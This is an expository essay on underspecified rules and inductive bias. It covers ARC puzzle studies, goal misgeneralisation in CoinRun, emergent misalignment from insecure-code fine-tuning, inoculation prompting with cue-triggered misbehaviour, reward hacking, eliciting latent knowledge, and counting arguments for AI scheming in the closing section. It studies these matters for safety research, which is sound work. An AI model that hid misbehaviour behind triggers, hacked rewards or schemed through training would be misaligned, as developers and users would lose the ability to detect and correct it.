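In one puzzle, each input contains several objects, and the output omits the highest and the lowest. One participant and Claude both described this rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour code, and remove the first two on the list. This fits every demonstration but produced the wrong grid on the test. o3's rule, to remove all the smallest objects, didn't fit the demonstrations.

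Coincidences like Gemini's are not very surprising. Suppose there are three demonstrations with four objects each, and two objects disappear every time. A rule unrelated to the intended one would have a 1 in 6 chance of removing the right pair in any one demonstration, and a 1 in 216 chance of doing so in all three. A solver that tried 200 such unrelated rules would have a 60% chance of finding at least one that fits. A solver that thinks of "top and bottom" first would have no need to try the others.

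In another puzzle, the output is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent colour codes, put them in numerical order and return the second smallest. If a row has the codes 3, 5 and 8 in that order, both rules return 5. If the order is 5, 3, 8, the intended rule returns 3 and Claude's still returns 5. Claude's rule gave the correct answer on the test grid, so a benchmark that scores only the output grids would have counted this as a success.

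The table shows how often this happened. Each solver had one attempt per puzzle, and the models had a medium reasoning budget and could run Python code.

| Solver | Form of the puzzle | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Pictures | 73.0% | about 7% |
| o3 | Numbers | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Numbers | 60.4% | about 27% |
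| Claude Sonnet 4 | Numbers | 55.0% | about 19% |

On about 20% of all the puzzles, o3 produced the right grid with a rule that the designers did not intend or that did not fit the demonstrations. For people, the figure is about 5%. Only some of these are cases of underspecification, because a rule that fails a demonstration does not fit as well as the intended one. The 27% is therefore an upper limit on how often o3 reached a correct answer through an unintended rule that fit the demonstrations.

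### Whether the comparison is fair

People saw coloured pictures, while the models in the table read rows of digits. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take some of the same shortcuts if they worked from digits, but nobody has tested this. They also counted words in the rules and found that people mentioned things like shapes and lines more often than models did, and things like cells, rows and values less often. The format could explain much of this difference too.

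Beger and colleagues also gave the models the puzzles as pictures, but the models misread them so badly that the results are hard to compare. The accuracy of o3 fell to 29.2% with Python and 5.6% without it, and the models often got even the size of the grid wrong. When given pictures, o3 stated the intended rule on 40.0% of the puzzles, more often than it drew the right grid. Gemini stated the rule on 23.5% and drew the right grid on only 5.8%. The models therefore understood more of the puzzles than their accuracy suggests, but it remains unclear whether pictures make their preferences more like people's.

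A cleaner test would show a model the same demonstrations twice, with the digits for the colours swapped the second time. The intended rule fits both versions, while a rule that depends on the order of the codes will usually fail one of them. Fitting the demonstrations would then rule out most such rules, and the model's prior about colour codes would matter much less. Preliminary experiments by Beger and colleagues suggest that models have become overly dependent on the standard codes in ARC-AGI-1 (the original ARC) and ARC-AGI-2.

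Missing data is a more serious problem for the human figure. Participants' rules are available only for correct answers, and about 19% of those were missing or too unclear to classify. In the very unlikely case that all of these were unintended or incorrect, the human share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. If they were like the rest, the share would be about 9%. The gap between people and o3 is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

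Solvers may not describe the rule they actually use. Beger and colleagues found that the models' grids matched their stated rules in over 90% of the cases they checked. A match suggests that the model used its stated rule if the intended and unintended rules predict different grids. When both predict the correct grid, as in the puzzle about the middle colour, the check can't show which rule produced it.

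A model's choice of rule can also change from one attempt to the next. When Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 test cases, the overall percentages hardly changed, but the rule fell into the same category in all three runs for only 54% to 56% of the cases. Gemini's sorting rule is therefore one that the model sometimes gives for that puzzle, but may not give every time. Newer models might also choose differently, since Beger and colleagues tested none released after these three.

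### Programs fitted to wrong answers

Wrong answers can also reveal a solver's rule. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) worked out possible rules for thousands of them in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*. Their human data came from H-ARC, a study in which over 1,700 people attempted ARC's 800 public puzzles, with up to three tries at each. The researchers kept 7,402 wrong attempts after removing blank grids, copies of grids shown in the puzzle, and larger grids with only one or two wrong cells, which could easily be slips of the mouse.

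Their method starts from a program that carries out the intended rule, written in a small language designed for ARC with 160 operations such as "rotate", "recolour" and "find the most common colour". A language model, a version of Gemini, receives the puzzle, the program and one wrong answer, and suggests changes to a few lines that might make the program produce that answer. For each distinct wrong grid, the researchers collected 15 suggestions, with limits of two, four or eight changed lines. They ran every edited program on the test input and kept those that reproduced the wrong grid, allowing up to two mismatched cells in larger grids.

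In one puzzle, the correct program looks up the least common colour in the grid. Replacing that step with the fixed colour green reproduces one participant's answer. The participant may have noticed that the colour was green in an example and missed that it was the least common. Errors like this, in which the solver uses the wrong feature or value, made up about 45% of the human errors that the method could reproduce on the 400 training puzzles.

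The method found at least one program for 49% of the human attempts. LeGris and colleagues also applied it to two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, which answered each training puzzle ten times. They ran GPT-OSS at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The method reproduced between 51% and 63% of the models' wrong answers, depending on the model and effort level.

People and models both tended towards shorter rules. The editing procedure also tends to shorten programs, because it replaces lines and then deletes any that no longer affect the output. To measure this bias, the researchers ran the same procedure on correct answers. On the training puzzles, the resulting programs were 5% shorter than the originals, while the programs for people's wrong answers were 19% shorter. On 56 puzzles that people and every version of the models sometimes got wrong, the extra shortening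 for wrong answers was 12 percentage points for Qwen, the most accurate model, and 29 for GPT-OSS at low effort, the least accurate.

About 77% of the human errors that the method reproduced correspond to programs that get none of the training pairs right, and another 21% correspond to programs that get only some of them right. So although the overlap in errors looks like a shared simplicity prior, simplicity was mostly not choosing among programs that fit all the training pairs. In one puzzle, the solver has to colour the odd shape out red and the others blue. The most common wrong answer matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two training pairs and fails for the third.

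LeGris and colleagues suggest that people settle for a rule that seems good enough instead of checking it against everything they have seen. The order of the examples gives this some support. Of the programs that fit only some of the pairs in a training puzzle, 41% fit just the first one or more and 17% just the last one or more. The order would not affect an ideal Bayesian learner's conclusions. But puzzle designers may tend to put simpler examples first, in which case a rule that leaves out a later complication would fit the early pairs anyway.

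### Differences between human and model errors

Some differences between people and models remained when the researchers compared errors on the same puzzles. Programs for the models' errors more often contained an added arithmetic step, such as doubling a number or adding one. These steps appeared in about 5% of human errors and 10% to 16% of model errors, depending on the model and effort level. Programs for people's errors more often left out a step that draws or recolours something, which happened in about 12% of human errors and 2% to 9% of model errors.

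The arithmetic steps fit with Gemini's use of colour codes and with the rule the definers chose for puzzle 3a301edc. They may also have the same explanation. GPT-OSS takes only text as input, and it may be more likely to try doubling a number when the whole puzzle consists of numbers.

LeGris and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors by the operations that each program added or removed. Given one human and one model error on the same puzzle, a classifier ranked them correctly 65% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For Qwen and for GPT-OSS at high effort, which were more accurate than people, the figures were between 57% and 63%, not reliably better than guessing. The stronger models' errors may therefore be more like people's, although counts of operations describe a rule only crudely and the test covered only 56 puzzles.

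The order of puzzle difficulty also differed between people and models. Across the 400 training puzzles, the rank correlation between people's success rates and a model's was 0.30 to 0.34, where 1 means the same order of difficulty. Between models, it was 0.49 to 0.82. LeGris and colleagues take this as a sign that people and models may have different inductive biases. The difference could also reflect ability. A puzzle that requires copying a large pattern might be tedious for a person but easy for a model, even if both find the rule immediately.

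### How often ties cause errors

Because the method produces programs, the researchers could run them on the training pairs and count the wrong answers that came from one that fit every pair. These are the errors that underspecification can cause, as in puzzle 3a301edc, but they were rare.

| Solver | Accuracy on the training puzzles | Reproduced errors whose program fits some training pairs | Reproduced errors whose program fits all training pairs |
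|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59.9% | 20.9% | 1.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 20.2% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 40.0% | 6.7% |

In the last two columns, the human figures cover all the puzzles in the study and the model figures cover only the 56 shared ones, so the difference between 1.7% and 6.7% could partly reflect the choice of puzzles. Either way, these numbers limit how much of ARC's difficulty differing priors can explain. The 1.7% amounts to about 62 of the 3,636 human attempts that the method reproduced. In most of the others, the solver's apparent rule failed at least one example, so the solver could have found the error by checking the rule against the examples, without knowing the designer's preferences.

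Stronger models may be better at rejecting rules that don't fit, which would help explain Qwen's higher share. As those mistakes become rarer, ties make up more of the remaining errors, even if there are fewer ties. If the percentages from the 56 puzzles held for all 400, GPT-OSS at low effort would make about 47 such errors and Qwen about 20, each out of roughly 4,000 answers.

The method probably misses some ties. It found no program for about half of the human errors, and some of those may come from rules that fit every example. It also searches only near the intended rule, changing at most eight lines and adding none, so it can't easily find rules that are longer or use a completely different idea. For example, the arithmetic rule for puzzle 3a301edc, with its colour codes and special case for single cells, may be too far from the geometric rule for the search to find.

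A larger omission is that the analysis covers only wrong answers. An unintended rule often gives the correct test grid, as Claude's rule for the middle colour did, so the analysis misses it. The ConceptARC results suggest that this happens fairly often with models. The two studies are therefore compatible, because models can regularly choose unintended rules while few of their errors come from those rules, as long as the intended and unintended rules usually give the same test grid.

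Some of the errors counted as ties may not be ties. The method often found several different programs for the same wrong grid, and it can't identify which of them, if any, the solver had in mind. A person who misapplied the intended rule might draw a grid that matches an unintended rule. The programs that fit none of the training pairs raise the same doubt, since a person who had looked at the examples would probably have a rule that worked for at least one of them. Some of these programs may describe the answer but have little to do with how the person reached it.

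### Scores in December 2026

The best current models make very few errors on these puzzles. In ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists scores up to 20 November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 all have 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2, they have 95.8%, 94.2% and 93.8%, respectively. ARC Prize calculates such scores, including those in its *Claude Opus 5* (2026), on "semi-private" sets, whose puzzles it doesn't publish.

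Average human scores are much lower. Crowd-workers in the H-ARC study solved 76% of the public training puzzles and 64% of the public evaluation puzzles. For 99% of the evaluation puzzles, though, at least one of the roughly ten people assigned to the puzzle solved it. The semi-private set contains different puzzles, so the comparison is only approximate, but the best models are clearly far more accurate than a typical person.

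Systems with far less computing power have also improved quickly. According to ARC Prize, the best entry in its 2025 competition scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's entry reached 91.25% in the 2026 competition, whose results came out on 4 December.

Scores this high limit how far the models' preferences can differ from the designers'. If a model solves 98.5% of a hidden set with two tries per puzzle, unintended rules can account for failures on at most 1.5% of the puzzles. The second try lets a model with two candidate rules submit an answer from each, as the orchestrator did for puzzle 3a301edc.

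Ten entries from three companies share the top ARC-AGI-1 score in ARC Prize's list, 98.5%. They may all be failing on the same one or two puzzles. This could happen if a puzzle is ambiguous and the models all give the same answer but the answer key has a different one, if the key is wrong, or if a puzzle is very hard.

A model can score well without using the intended rules. In the ConceptARC study, o3 scored slightly higher than people but relied on unintended or incorrect rules about four times as often. No comparable analysis exists for GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2, so it is unknown whether they now tend to use the same rules as people or still use others that produce the same grids. It would help to add a second test grid to each puzzle, designed so that the intended rule and its most likely alternatives give different answers.

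Agreement with people would not show that a model started out with anything like core knowledge. A model trained on many of the 800 public puzzles can learn what sort of rule Chollet, their designer, likes. This learned prior may work as well as an innate one on new ARC puzzles, but it might fail on puzzles from a designer with different habits, where a person would fall back on more general expectations.

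The system around a model also affects its score. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Several agents separately write and test programs, then a refiner inspects their solutions and revises the candidate answers. Frieder attributes the result to a combination of many design and training choices. Rules that fail an example were the main source of errors in LeGris and colleagues' data. Testing programs removes these rules and doesn't require any preference between the rules that pass.

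In ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, the solver plays unfamiliar games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the games still assume only core knowledge. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. It wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand.

At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 98.6% when the software also preserved its reasoning between requests. The weights were the same in both cases, so two systems can differ by 36 percentage points even if their underlying models learned the same things in training.

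These games, unlike ordinary ARC puzzles, also let a solver choose its own evidence, as people do in Wason's task. A solver with an unusual prior can therefore still find the right rule if it considers that rule at some point, though it might need more moves.

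## When the underspecified rule is an AI system's goal

If a model picks an unintended rule for a grid puzzle, the worst result is one wrong grid. The same kind of tie can arise between goals when developers train an AI system, and a capable system with the wrong goal can do more harm than one that just makes mistakes. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. If two goals earn the same reward in every training situation, the reward can't determine which one the agent learns.

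### A coin at the end of every level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) set up such a tie in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, must get past enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. The layout varied from level to level, but during training the coin was always at the right end, beside a wall. "Reach the coin" and "go to the end" therefore earned the same reward.

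When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as well as before. Agents trained from different seeds did the same. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but the intended goal did not. The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin.

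An agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may just reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The standard agent kept running past the coin instead of seeking it out.

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of them greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin and ran to the end in test levels, and doing it in more of them reduced this further. An agent that runs to the end still gets a randomly placed coin a little over half the time, so with the coin moved in 2% of levels, an agent with the unintended goal would have missed the reward in only about 1% of all training levels.

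However, a few separating cases are not always enough. In another game, a mouse had to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. The researchers then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner. Going to the exact corner no longer always worked, but these agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

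In a third test, the reward was a yellow line, and the agent later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of the runs that counted. The language models that learned what a "dax" was had tended to go by shape instead of color.

"Go to the end" is also only a guess about what the CoinRun agent learned, because "go to the wall" would explain most of its behaviour equally well. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. It kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. But the system's critic, which estimates future reward, had learned a different rule from the same levels. It gave the highest values to positions just before the wall.

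*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) defines the problem without referring to reward, so the definition also covers language models. A system misgeneralises its goal if it could do the intended task in a new setting, but its behaviour there fits some other goal. The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

One case uses Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The prompt contained ten examples in which the model evaluates an expression such as $x + y - 3$ by asking the user for the unknown values. Every example had exactly two unknowns, so "ask for whatever you don't know" and "ask at least one question before answering" both fit. Gopher behaved correctly when there were one or three unknowns, which rules out "always ask two questions". But when there were none, it asked redundant questions, such as "What's 6?"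 when given 6 + 2. The prompt also included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known, so it stated the intended rule, but the examples apparently outweighed it.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. As Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*, the models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. They praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

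The training data fit at least two rules, "write insecure code when asked for code" and "act maliciously towards the user". Both predict the same insecure code, but they predict different replies to a user who says they are bored.

A control experiment supports this reading. Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but rewrote the requests so that the user asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Models trained on this version showed no broad misbehaviour in the standard tests. A malicious assistant and a helpful one would both supply the code when asked, so the code is no longer evidence of malice.

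A model can learn a general rule that is only loosely related to its training examples. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned models on unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. This training caused some broad misbehaviour, but training on popular tastes did not. Nothing in the examples connects recorder solos to malice, so the connection presumably came from the models' earlier training.

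### Why training finds the general rule

Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared a narrow solution, in which the model misbehaves only on the training task, with the general one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo's team found the general solution much easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability. This means that the inductive bias of fine-tuning favours the general solution.

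Zhang and colleagues looked for the narrow solution by repeatedly training one model on risky financial advice. They varied how the step size changed during training, hoping that some runs would reach a different solution. A promising run would have lower training loss and better behaviour on unrelated questions than another run. The largest such advantage became small as they tested on more questions, so most of the apparent differences were probably noise. However, they used only one model and one dataset, and varied only the step-size schedule.

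Changing which parts of the network can learn has a larger effect. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice in one area, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave unsafe advice there and in other areas, such as home repairs. If $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the two rates, they found that

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}).$$

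The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes about 1.64. For medicine and home repairs, one line fit all five models and many training settings ($R^2 = 0.97$). Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so these changes usually reduced the spread of the behaviour only by making the model learn less of it.

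The slope $\beta$ was 0.37 when Mukherjee and colleagues updated only the last three layers, compared with 0.63 for the first three. Suppose both lines pass through the point where 50% unsafe medical advice goes with 20% unsafe repair advice. At 95% unsafe medical advice, unsafe repair advice would then be 58% with the first three layers updated and 41% with the last three. The examples are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the choice of layers, which is part of the learner's inductive bias.

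This doesn't work for every behaviour. Models that learned to flatter users on legal questions flattered them to a similar degree on other topics, whichever layers the researchers updated. The shared line is also less reliable than you might expect from the 0.97. When the researchers predicted unsafe behaviour in a model they had left out of the fit, the median $R^2$ was 0.67.

### What the general rule is

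Researchers disagree about what a model has learned when it misbehaves across many situations. One view is that language models can play many characters, or personas, and that fine-tuning on bad behaviour changes which one they play. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose that a default persona influences a model's behaviour under every prompt. Training that changes the default should therefore affect behaviour widely, while training under a prompt that evokes a very different persona should affect behaviour only under that prompt.

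They fine-tuned 120 models on four behaviours, including sycophancy and mentioning goblins, under 15 different system prompts (the instructions that come before a user's message). Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activations from their default state. The further a prompt moved them, the more the trained behaviour stayed confined to that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

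Zhao and colleagues provide stronger evidence from an intervention. They first used ordinary web text to train a model to respond to a "playful" prompt as it would by default, and then taught it sycophancy under that prompt. The earlier training reduced the gap between the model's sycophancy under the playful prompt and its average under other prompts from 26.0 to 5.6. The sycophancy examples were the same, so the earlier training had changed how the model generalised from them.

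*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) rejects the persona explanation. Li, Dai and colleagues used the original model's activations to measure how close each test question was to the fine-tuning data. The closer a question was, the worse the fine-tuned model behaved on it, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models simply told to play an evil character showed no such pattern. The same training content also caused about half as much broad misbehaviour on average when it was written as code instead of as advice or chat.

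The correlation of −0.73 probably makes individual questions look more predictable than they are. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the noise, and they report the layer with the best result. Still, both teams found that the model's prior matters, and both could use measurements from before fine-tuning to partly predict how widely a behaviour would spread. They disagree about what the prior consists of.

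The general rule may not be a single rule. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets, and found that models that misbehaved at similar overall rates could do so in very different ways. Accidental features of the data can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad responses differed in length. After equalising the lengths, the researchers could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

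### Inoculation prompting

Tan and colleagues found a way to change which rule a model learns without changing the responses in its training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally learns both habits and applies them to other questions. But when the researchers added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English, often in capitals. When they used a prompt about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals. They call this method *inoculation prompting*.

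Bayes' rule can explain this. Compare the rules "always answer in Spanish" and "answer in Spanish when told to". Without the added prompt, a Spanish answer to an English question is almost certain under the first rule and very unlikely under the second. If its probability under the second rule is 1 in 1,000, each example multiplies the odds in favour of the first by about 1,000. With the prompt, a Spanish answer is almost certain under both rules, so the odds barely change. They still strongly favour the second rule, because the model started out following instructions about language. The prompt doesn't account for the capital letters, so the model still learns those from the examples.

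Inoculation deliberately makes the examples ambiguous, so the prior determines which interpretation the model learns. Tan and colleagues' explanation is that the prompt makes the Spanish less surprising, which reduces the pressure on training to change the model's behaviour in general. Wichers and colleagues sketch a similar mathematical model in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). In it, training pushes a trait towards a level that depends on the rewards or labels but not on the prompt, so if the prompt already produces the trait, training adds less of it.

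If this is right, a prompt should work only if the model already connects it with the behaviour. Tan and colleagues tested this by first training a small model to speak Spanish when told "You are Bob" and to use capitals when told "You are Alice". "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked less well as a substitute for an instruction to use capitals.

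Inoculation also reduces emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misbehaviour from three datasets, including insecure code. A prompt worded like an effective one, but without any mention of flawed code, did not. The inoculated models still wrote insecure code without the prompt, so fine-tuning can reach a fairly narrow solution. The simple Bayesian explanation doesn't quite predict that they would still write it, because the malice in the prompt would also explain the insecure code. Perhaps the prompt made such code more likely, but not so likely that the model had nothing left to learn from the examples.

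### Bad behaviour behind a trigger

Even "misbehave when told to" is underspecified, because the examples don't determine which prompts count as telling the model to misbehave. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training models on 90 questions whose answers match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Without inoculation, the models said they were Hitler in 31% of their answers when asked their name. The researchers then inoculated ten models with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of these rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but did so almost every time when given the inoculation prompt again. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often led models to make the claim.

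The same problem affects other ways of preventing emergent misalignment. The table shows how often the models misbehaved on ordinary questions and on questions with a cue from the training data.

| Training data | Ordinary questions | With a cue | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish (GPT-4o) | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions | A mention of fishing, seafood or the sea |
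| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat (GPT-4o) | below 0.4% | 25.0% | An instruction to answer as a Python string |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats (GPT-4o) | near 0% | 0.41% | An instruction to answer as a Python string |
| Insecure code that users asked for (GPT-4.1) | near 0% | 7.1% | A mention of preparing a class |

Harmless examples rule out "always misbehave", but they fit "misbehave in contexts that look like code" and "write insecure code and behave well otherwise" equally well. A developer who tested only ordinary questions would conclude that the model was safe. The last row also limits what can be concluded from the control experiment by Betley and colleagues, whose standard tests found no broad misbehaviour. However, GPT-4o trained on the same data misbehaved in only 0.3% of its answers when the class was mentioned, so the effect differs between models.

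An inoculation prompt may trigger less misbehaviour after training if the model generates its own training examples. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers, the prompt later produced misbehaviour in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the examples. This fits the explanation based on surprise, since a model's own answers are already likely given the prompt.

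More recent work replaces the English prompt with an invented token, so that ordinary users can't trigger the behaviour by accident. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), related cues still brought misbehaviour back. On one set of questions, the misbehaviour rate rose from 21% to 51% when the prompt mentioned quarantine. Prompts that negated the token often had a similar effect. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, train a new token while the rest of the model stays fixed, use it for inoculation and then remove it. This worked better than other forms of inoculation and reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. It failed for sycophancy and harassment. They conclude that the method keeps users from reaching the harmful behaviour but doesn't remove it from the model.

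Zhao and colleagues instead specify how the model should behave outside the training prompt, which the original examples leave out. They do this by adding a penalty for changing a reference persona during training. In reinforcement learning, the penalty cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy.

### Inferring what people want

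Instead of writing down a goal, developers could have an AI system infer it by watching people, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. This is difficult because people make mistakes. A person who eats cake every evening may want cake, or may want to lose weight but have little self-control. The system has to infer both what people want and how they act on it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent what a person wants as a reward function $R$ and how that person chooses actions as a *planner*, $p$. The planner takes the reward function and returns a policy $\pi$, which gives the person's action in every situation, so $p(R) = \pi$. Many pairs of planner and reward function produce the same policy.

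| Account of the person | What they want | How they choose |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Realistic wants, $R$ | Imperfectly, with human biases |
| Indifferent | Nothing | By a fixed habit that ignores their wants |
| Perfectly rational | To do exactly what they do at each moment | Always the best action |
| Perfectly irrational | To avoid whatever they do at each moment | Always the worst action |
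| Reasonable, reversed | The opposite of $R$ | By the same planner applied to the opposite of their wants |

More observation can't distinguish between these accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the system already knows what the person would do in every situation, and the accounts still fit equally well. A system that simply picks one and acts on it could do great harm. If it picks the last one, it will work towards the opposite of what the person wants.

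Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a simplicity prior, the natural remedy, makes things worse. A short program can produce the policy from any account that fits, by applying the account's planner to its reward function, so no such account can be much shorter than the policy. The indifferent, perfectly rational and perfectly irrational accounts are close to this minimum, because a short program can build each of them from the policy. The reversed account is about as long as the reasonable one, since it adds little more than two minus signs.

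The reasonable account is probably much longer. It has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are, and the policy alone doesn't contain this information. For instance, it has to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If the reasonable account is 100 bits longer than the indifferent one, the simplicity prior gives the indifferent one $2^{100}$ times as much probability.

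Armstrong and Mindermann support this last step with informal arguments, not a proof. They also have to exclude some description languages, because a language can be rigged so that the reasonable account is the single symbol "0". Their result about the reversed account is firmer, since it needs only a language in which minus signs add little length. But "about as long" still allows for a difference of a few bits, and a ten-bit difference corresponds to odds of about 1,000 to 1. The theorem doesn't establish which account would be shorter.

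People infer each other's wants and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone can't supply these assumptions. The same problem arises when people try to infer the goals of machines. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralisation includes a prior over the goals an agent might have, and they admit that a useful prior is hard to define.

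### The two reporters

Asking an AI system what it knows leads to another tie. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described it in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) with the example of a system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the security cameras will show, and in doing so may work out things they don't show, such as that a thief has put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. The developers want to train a *reporter*, an additional part of the network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

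People train the reporter on cases where they are confident of the answer. One rule that fits these cases is to report what the system knows. Another is to report what a person who had seen the footage would believe. The two rules give the same answers as long as the people are right. When a thief fools the camera, the first rule gives the answer that the diamond is gone, and the second gives the answer that it is safe.

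For photographs of birds and cars, one correctly labelled bird in a street could show which rule was intended. Here, a case that separated the two rules would also fool the person writing the labels. If such a case got into the training data, that person would label the diamond as safe, and the second rule would fit the data better than the first.

A preference for simple rules might not help either. The first reporter has to translate the system's internal concepts into human ones, which could be difficult if the system represents the world very differently than people do. The second has to predict human beliefs, which also takes a complicated model, but a system trained on human text may already contain one. So which rule is simpler depends on what the network has already learned.

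### Learning the human prior

In 2020, Christiano proposed a different approach, in which developers could try to use a human's prior if a network's prior favours the wrong rules. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* explains a simplified version. The photographs of birds and cars can illustrate it, with labelled photographs of birds in woods for training and unlabelled photographs of birds in streets as the new cases.

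First, a computer searches for a text $z$ that would help a person label the photographs, such as a set of notes on what birds and cars look like. It looks for the text that maximises

$$\log P_H(z) + \sum_i \log P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z),$$

where $x_i$ is a training photograph and $y_i$ its label. The first term measures how plausible a person finds the notes before seeing the data. The second measures how well a person who relies on the notes predicts the labels. Up to a constant, the sum is the logarithm of the notes' posterior probability, with the person supplying both the prior and the likelihood.

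Notes describing birds as "the pictures with trees" would predict the training labels well, but a person would find them implausible. Notes about wings and beaks predict the labels equally well and have a much higher prior, so they are chosen instead.

Next, people use the winning notes to label a random sample of the new photographs. Finally, the developers train a network on those labels and use it to label the rest. The sample comes from the same source as the remaining photographs, so the usual guarantees for new cases apply. The network's own prior still affects how it generalizes from the sample, but no longer determines whether it classifies photographs by bird or by background.

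The main difficulty is the size of $z$. A large model learns far more from its data than fits in a few pages, so notes that captured it all would be too long for anyone to read, let alone judge for plausibility as a whole. Other AI systems could help people evaluate the notes piece by piece, but people would then have to trust those systems. A powerful search might also find notes that persuade people without being true.

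*Imitative Generalisation* describes the method as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. A discussion in *notes on learning the prior* mentions a possible way forward, which again involves the two reporters. If developers could get a model to report what it knows, they might be able to restrict it to acting on knowledge that people can understand.

### Counting arguments for scheming

The most extreme form of this tie involves an AI system that behaves well in training only because it expects that doing so will help it pursue some other goal later. AI safety researchers call this *scheming*. A schemer could fit the training data perfectly with almost any long-term goal, since good behaviour would serve nearly all of them.

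This suggests an argument for expecting schemers. *counting arguments in ai safety* gives its general form. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we are much more likely to get an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. A schemer can have many different goals, while a system that isn't scheming must have one from a much smaller set. Training should therefore be more likely to produce a schemer. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, examined the argument in a report on scheming.

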